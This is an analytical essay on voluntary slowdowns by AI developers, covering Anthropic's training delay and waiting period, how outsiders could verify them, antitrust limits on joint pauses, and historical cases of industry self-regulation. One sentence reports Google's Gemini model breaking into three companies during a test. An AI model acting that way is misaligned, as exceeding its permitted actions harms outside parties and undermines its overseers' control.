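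The company also adopted a waiting period, which Lotz (2026) calls experimental in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait gives people some time to study a new model before it helps build its successor.

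Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about 12% of the cycle, a 60-day wait for half, and a 90-day wait for three-quarters. Researchers could still use the previous model in the meantime, so the work would slow by less than these figures suggest, and a 14-day wait would serve more to test the idea than to slow the research.

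The six-week delay is a larger concession. Amodei called it "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of that lead over China.

Anthropic's delay looks smaller beside the speed at which the company now works. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year that included a six-week halt to all such work would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace. The actual delay applied only to pretraining one model.

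Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but Amodei published his proposals for binding his competitors at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which of the two investors were responding to.

### Who can check

| Promise | Who could see a breach | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Anyone, because customers would notice a new model | Reputation |
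| Anthropic's six-week delay | Staff, and evaluators with access to training plans | Reputation; possible claims by investors if the announcement was false |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Staff, and evaluators who can see how researchers use each model | Reputation |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Staff, and evaluators once OpenAI admits them | Reputation |
| The accord's auditors and committees | The public, if companies name them; only insiders can judge their work | Reputation; Trump's displeasure |

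One objection to the delay is that outsiders could not see the original starting date and will not see the new one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such an obvious deception. That is plausible, given that two Anthropic researchers resigned in September over the risks and said so publicly, but it depends on someone being willing to give up their job.

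Anthropic's stock-market listing provides a second check. The company began trading on 19 November, after its original starting date had come up for decision. American law lets investors sue if a prospectus misstates or leaves out facts important to the value of the shares, and the same broad principle covers later announcements. Executives who invented a delay would therefore risk legal action as well as their reputations, which makes a flat lie less likely. Anthropic could still end the delay early if it said so, and a prospectus that warns of possible delays would not show whether a particular one was genuine.

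Evaluators inside the company could settle the matter more directly. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that Anthropic planned to give its evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic agreed in October to be assessed by METR, and Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun.

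An evaluator with that access could check when Anthropic had scheduled pretraining and whether it started early. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He calls the original commitment excellent and still considers the access evaluators have useful. But if the restrictions cover training schedules or the use of new models in research, evaluators cannot confirm either of Anthropic's November promises.

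Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative points out that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. One of that foundation's founders now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed was not obviously flattering, but it is poor evidence of independence because it supported Amodei's argument for slowing down. A report that Anthropic had broken a promise would be better evidence.

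The 14-day wait would be especially hard to verify from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares limits on self-improvement with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions.

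Even serious accidents can stay hidden for months. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had inquired.

### Whether rivals slowed too

One LessWrong commenter estimated that OpenAI lost about as much time in the autumn as Anthropic later gave up. OpenAI lost that time because of its own safety problems, before Anthropic's announcement, so it was not following Anthropic's example. By early December, no other developer appeared to have postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's delay.

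Google seems to have kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unsympathetic account on a site that reposts political news, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Releases are an imperfect guide to training, since a company may have trained a model months before selling it. But these four suggest that Hassabis's support for the September essay did not make Google hold back its products.

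Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to evaluators, which is much less burdensome than losing training time. This fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but so far competitors have copied only the easier practices.

### The argument over a law

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He prefers regulation to voluntary pacing because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because both are slow to act.

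The law Amodei outlined in November would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. According to Hot Air's hostile commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the government could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants compulsory embedded evaluators and the longer waiting period. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

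OpenAI has also asked for compulsory rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) three days before Amodei's first essay. Capability limits that applied to every developer would address the worry that one company's restraint only helps another.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Il Foglio makes a similar argument about evaluators, saying that a burden Anthropic has accepted voluntarily becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else.

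Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe what they say. They could be sincere and still profit from the rules, as could the DNA companies that want compulsory screening. The charge of self-interest fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Testing and audits cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, but a waiting period for frontier models would restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic, and let a newcomer with a weaker model catch up.

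Trump's main objection is about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said after the September essay, and he dismissed fear of AI as a hoax. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he rejects a complete halt. He thinks the American lead is large enough that the United States can give up some of it for safety, and he wants stricter export controls to protect the rest. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to curb China's development, which suggests that he cannot count on Beijing to slow down in return.

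Trump's remark depends on the assumption that a lead in AI would be permanent. Under that condition, the two firms in the earlier example would always race. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for any agreement.

### When a shared slowdown becomes a cartel

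Anthropic could delay its own model without raising competition-law problems, but agreeing with OpenAI on the same six-week delay would have been an agreement between rivals to release new products later. Amodei concedes that some coordination would be "legally challenging". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on pace.

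Two cases against carmakers explain the caution. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over joint research that the companies had presented as a public-spirited effort against smog. The government alleged that they had used the research since 1953 to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, partly by agreeing not to install them ahead of one another. The defendants settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents free of charge.

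In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Between 2009 and 2014 the three carmakers held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, which assured each company that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission found that agreeing not to compete on cleaner technology broke competition law even without price fixing.

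The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardise the AdBlue tank's filler opening and discuss the quality of the liquid. A common opening doesn't limit how thoroughly each company cleans its exhaust, but an agreed tank size can remove a company's reason to clean it better than its competitors do.

A safety standard is easier to defend if it sets a minimum that any company may exceed, newcomers can meet it on fair terms, the evidence for it is public, and each company still decides its own prices and launch dates without telling its rivals. The accord's auditors and board committees fit that description fairly well. So did the vaccine pledge of 2020, because the drug companies tied it to evidence the FDA already required. A joint waiting period or a shared limit on capability is much closer to the agreed tank size, because it stops a company from going further than the others.

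Developers could point out that they would be holding back something dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that protected the public. The difference is real, but an American court might refuse to consider it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was harmful.

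The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, one of the existing partial antitrust exemptions, reduces the damages that companies risk over some joint research and standard-setting. It does not clearly cover an agreement to do less research. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue, but customers and competitors could still sue. Congress could exempt such an agreement, or make it unnecessary by imposing the same waiting period on every developer.

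## What made the commitments last, lapse or become law

The AI developers made most of their promises in the second half of 2026, so it is too early to tell how long they will keep them. The older cases are a better guide. The table lists all the cases by the year each commitment began.

| Commitment | What participants gave up | How long it lasted | Who checked | Cost of a breach | How it ended |
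|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowdowns* | | | | | |
| Gene-splicing pause, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Seven months | Readers of published work | Reputation | Safety bar, then funding rules |
| British GM crops, 1998 | Commercial planting | Over four years | Officials, scientists, protesters | No penalty in the agreement | Government decisions on each crop |
| Advertising of new drugs, 2005 | Early advertising | No set period in the industry code | Nobody | Embarrassment | Still voluntary |
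| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | Work on spread between mammals | One year | Peers and funders | Reputation, perhaps funding | Signatories ended it; US funding rules followed |
| Lithium battery cargo, 2014 | Some freight income | Just over a year | Each airline | Reputation | International ban |
| Edited embryos, 2015 | Use in patients | Eleven years so far, with one known breach | Nobody | Condemnation; prison in China | Continues alongside national bans |
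| OpenAI's first training pause, 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Staff | Reputation | Training resumed |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Pretraining of one model | At least six weeks | Staff, outside evaluators | Reputation, possible lawsuits | Under way |
| *Safety bars* | | | | | |
| Gene-splicing guidelines for companies, 1976 | Large cultures without permission | Decades, on looser terms | Federal committee, if firms applied | Weaker defence in court | Never became law for companies |
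| Reactor operators' inspectorate (INPO), 1979 | Dues, staff time, repairs | 47 years so far | Experts from other operators | Low ranking, referral to the regulator | Continues alongside federal rules |
| Reactor vents, 1989 | Cost of installation | 22 years | Federal regulator | Possible order to install | Became compulsory |
| Severe-accident guidelines, 1990s | Time for training and drills | About 30 years so far | Federal regulator, with a long gap | Minor findings | Still voluntary |
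| Airline safety team (CAST), 1997 | Money and staff time | Nearly 30 years so far | Federal regulator, CAST's analysts | Closer surveillance | Continues; part of the approach became law |
| Drug advertisements seen by children, 2005 | Part of the audience | 21 years so far | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | Still voluntary, often broken |
| DNA order screening, 2009 | Cost of screening | 17 years so far | Industry consortium, on joining | Some lost customers | Funding condition from 2026 |
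| COVID-19 vaccine pledge, 2020 | Early applications | Ten weeks at Pfizer | FDA | Rejected application | Fulfilled |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Development without adequate safeguards | 29 months | Anthropic | Reputation | Dropped |
| White House AI accord, 2026 | Cost of monitoring and audits | Since September | Auditors the companies hire | Reputation | New |

### Why safety bars last longer

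Seven of the ten safety bars lasted more than 15 years. The only slowdown to last that long was the promise to delay drug advertising, which was too vague for anyone to break.

Cost explains much of the difference between slowdowns and safety standards. A slowdown costs a firm more the longer it lasts. Much of the expense of meeting a safety standard comes at the start, when the firm buys better equipment or trains staff, and these investments may eventually pay for themselves.

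Duration is a poor measure of success, though, because most slowdowns are meant to end. A better measure is whether participants held back until the conditions they had set were met, as the biologists of 1974 and the British seed companies did. A safety bar may also last because nobody enforces it. The drug companies, for example, had little reason to abolish a limit on child audiences that they were free to ignore.

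### Testing five explanations

A fixed end date seems to help slowdowns last, because participants can work out what they are giving up. The 1974 pause ran until a planned meeting, and the seed companies agreed to limits for a set number of seasons. The flu researchers are a weaker example, since their pause lasted far longer than the 60 days they first announced. INPO and CAST have lasted for decades without an end date.

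In theory, an end date makes cooperation harder. Firms in the repeated version of the payoff example hold back because they would lose future cooperation if they broke the agreement, and in the final period they have none to lose. The researchers and companies in these cases probably held back anyway because they still needed something afterwards, such as grants for the biologists and permits for the seed companies.

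Having few participants helped the 1974 biologists, the 39 flu researchers and the nine vaccine makers keep their commitments. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke quotes, thinks biologists would find a voluntary consensus far harder today because their field is larger and more competitive. But the makers of just three drugs broke the limit on child audiences for years. Anthropic made its promise to pause alone, and dropped it because of competitors who had made no such promise. Non-participants also caused trouble for the embryo moratorium and DNA screening.

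Outside checks have had mixed results. Reactor operators neglected their severe-accident guidelines when federal inspectors stopped looking, and improved them when the inspectors came back. But INPO told Peach Bottom's owner about its bad management for years with little effect, and drug companies kept breaking their audience limit after researchers published the figures. Both pauses by biologists held without inspectors because publishing the work would have exposed a breach. Outside checks seem to help most when the activity is hard to see and someone can and will act on the findings.

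AI training is hard to observe, and auditors' methods are still limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026, the paper judged the top two levels not yet feasible and recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

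A credible threat of law explains why firms make promises better than it explains why they keep them. Every reactor covered by the threat of an order got a hardened vent, while most similar reactors outside it did not. But seed companies held back from planting GM crops in Britain even though ministers had no power to ban it, and airlines held back from carrying battery cargo even though Congress had barred American regulators from banning it on their own. Genetic engineering firms also seem to have mostly kept to the federal guidelines after Congress lost interest in regulating the industry.

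Low cost fits more of the cases than any other explanation. Airlines that earned little from carrying batteries refused to carry them, while most carriers that depended on freight did not. The seed companies could legally have sold few crops anyway. INPO's members got more electricity from their plants, and CAST expected its projects to save far more than they cost. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its promise to pause because keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors.

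Some of this reasoning is circular, because a firm's keeping a promise can be taken as evidence that the promise cost it little. The airlines are the most useful case here, since their dependence on freight was known independently of what they decided. There are also exceptions. Lilly waited for permission to grow larger cultures during a commercial race. Reactor operators neglected guidelines that would have cost them very little to maintain, so a low cost is not enough if nobody has a reason to keep the promise.

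### When a promise brings a law closer

Asilomar clearly hastened a binding rule, because the scientists had written much of the standard that NIH imposed on its grant-holders a year later. Airlines' refusal to carry battery cargo may have hastened the international ban, though the fire tests that prompted the refusal might have led to a ban anyway. DNA companies gave the American government a working method to build on, but the government was slow to require one.

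Voluntary commitments delayed binding rules for nuclear reactors. The regulator accepted the severe-accident guidelines in place of a requirement, and the voluntary installation of vents postponed the question of whether the vents would work in a blackout. The drug industry's code may also have helped stop a bill on advertisements that children might see.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) presents a theory in which firms can sometimes head off a campaign for a law by holding back voluntarily, because campaigning is costly. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost the public 4. The public would campaign and end up with 6. If firms volunteer measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the public doesn't campaign. It gets 7 instead of 6, and the firms avoid the strict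 law. But if the measures are worth only 2 and the public doesn't notice, it still doesn't campaign and ends up with 2 instead of 6.

The number of firms that join a voluntary commitment may affect whether it hastens or delays a law. Only some airlines refused to carry batteries and only some companies screened DNA orders, so supporters of a law could point to the firms that didn't. Every reactor operator had the severe-accident guidelines, so the industry could argue that a rule would add nothing. This pattern rests on very few cases. If it holds for AI, the accord signed by six leading companies may give opponents of legislation a better argument than Anthropic's delay, which no competitor has matched.

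### Responsible Care: a programme with a comparison group

In the chemical industry, unlike with INPO and CAST, firms inside the voluntary scheme can be compared with firms outside it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The association required its members to take part, but many chemical firms were not members.

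The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what results firms had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a firm could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm but had never done so.

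King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, compared members with non-members using the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions. They had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of firms in the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The comparison had three steps:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.
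2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year. A plant that emitted more than this got a worse score.
3. They averaged the scores of each firm's plants and compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved from year to year.

Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than similar firms in the same line of business. From 1990 their scores also improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members' scores did, when the standard deviation of annual changes was about 0.4.

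That gap was statistically significant at first, but not when King and Lenox used a stricter method that allowed for permanent differences between firms. The stricter method estimates the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore called the evidence for slower improvement weak, but they were more confident that members had not improved faster.

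The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Compared with the years before 1990, non-members' annual improvement appears to have sped up by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. One explanation King and Lenox suggest is that the programme drew public attention to the firms outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

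### Why polluters might join

A firm with a bad record gains more from joining a voluntary programme than a firm with a clean record. If it has an accident or is sued, it can point out that it followed the industry's accepted practices. A programme that never expels anyone may therefore attract the firms it most needs to change and relieve the pressure on them to improve.

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a study by Lenox and Jennifer Nash of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members who broke the rules. Lenox and Nash only speculated that the expulsions explained the difference,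 and four programmes are too few to establish that.

Expulsion is often the strongest penalty a trade association can impose. Lenox notes that fines could raise competition-law concerns, and that a firm can escape any penalty by leaving.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Their method relied partly on all of a company's plants joining together. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant would then be in the programme for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, making it a fairer test of membership's effect.

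They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of progress. The estimate assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the company's others, which may be wrong if the plants share engineers. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version of the paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

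### What outside certification added

The association announced in 2002 that members would need independent certification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that government rules by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

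Vidovic and her colleagues compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data from 1995 to 2010. In their preliminary results, certification had no statistically significant effect. Emissions fell in both groups, but members' plants still emitted more.

This may be because the auditors checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress, but the programme did not require any particular level of emissions. Still, certification of this kind has sometimes worked. The association modelled its scheme on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The two most systematic studies that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed found that plants certified under that standard cut pollution more than others did.

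King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine third-party checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. INPO fits this description, since its evaluators had a federal regulator behind them. The argument is also a reason to look closely at what the AI accord's auditors will measure, because a company could pass an audit of its monitoring procedures while its models were becoming more dangerous.

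### What the cases cannot settle

Five yes-or-no explanations can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only 18 commitments, so at least 14 combinations never occur in it. The explanations are also hard to separate when several apply to the same commitment. The vaccine pledge, for instance, was short, cost little to keep, had the FDA's backing and was signed by only nine companies. The cases are not independent either, since the flu researchers consciously followed the example of Asilomar.

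The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Suppose 12 of 15 famous examples of restraint involved a threat of law. That would be little evidence that threats work if the same share of dangerous industries that did nothing had also faced one. Loke acknowledges that his comparison probably missed industries where self-governance developed gradually, because he looked for distinct efforts. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government distrusts. Safer or better-trusted industries might behave differently.

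Researchers can disagree about whether a case succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Loke rated Leo Szilard's secrecy campaign among the most successful cases, while Katja Grace, who studied it in detail, found its success limited or ambiguous at best.

The chemical studies avoid some of these problems because they include firms that did not join. However, they cover only one programme, and King and Lenox warn against drawing general conclusions from a single case. The studies also measure mainly emissions, so they cannot show whether members had fewer serious accidents.

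### Whether nuclear history applies to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, much of it about weapons. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

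Some of these objections are weaker against comparisons with nuclear power, since private companies ran the reactors too. But the objection about the difficulty of detection remains strong, because INPO's evaluators could simply watch the staff at work.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can give people terms for describing a problem, make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing, and draw attention to approaches that failed. Learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good reason to study the history, but it isn't enough to support a prediction. Anyone who expects an AI inspectorate to work as INPO did has to show that AI companies would bear losses from each other's accidents, or face a regulator able to shut them down.

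In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect other countries to reject AI agreements that lock in one nation's lead. The Chinese press has already made much the same objection to Amodei's plan.

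Hatz also describes Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies obtained the project's secrets despite heavy security, and Ord argues that the leading AI developer's rivals would likewise stay close behind. If he is right, a lead gained by racing might not last, which would weaken one of the main reasons to race. But the leader would also have little time for safety research, so Ord thinks this research should not wait until powerful AI is nearly ready.
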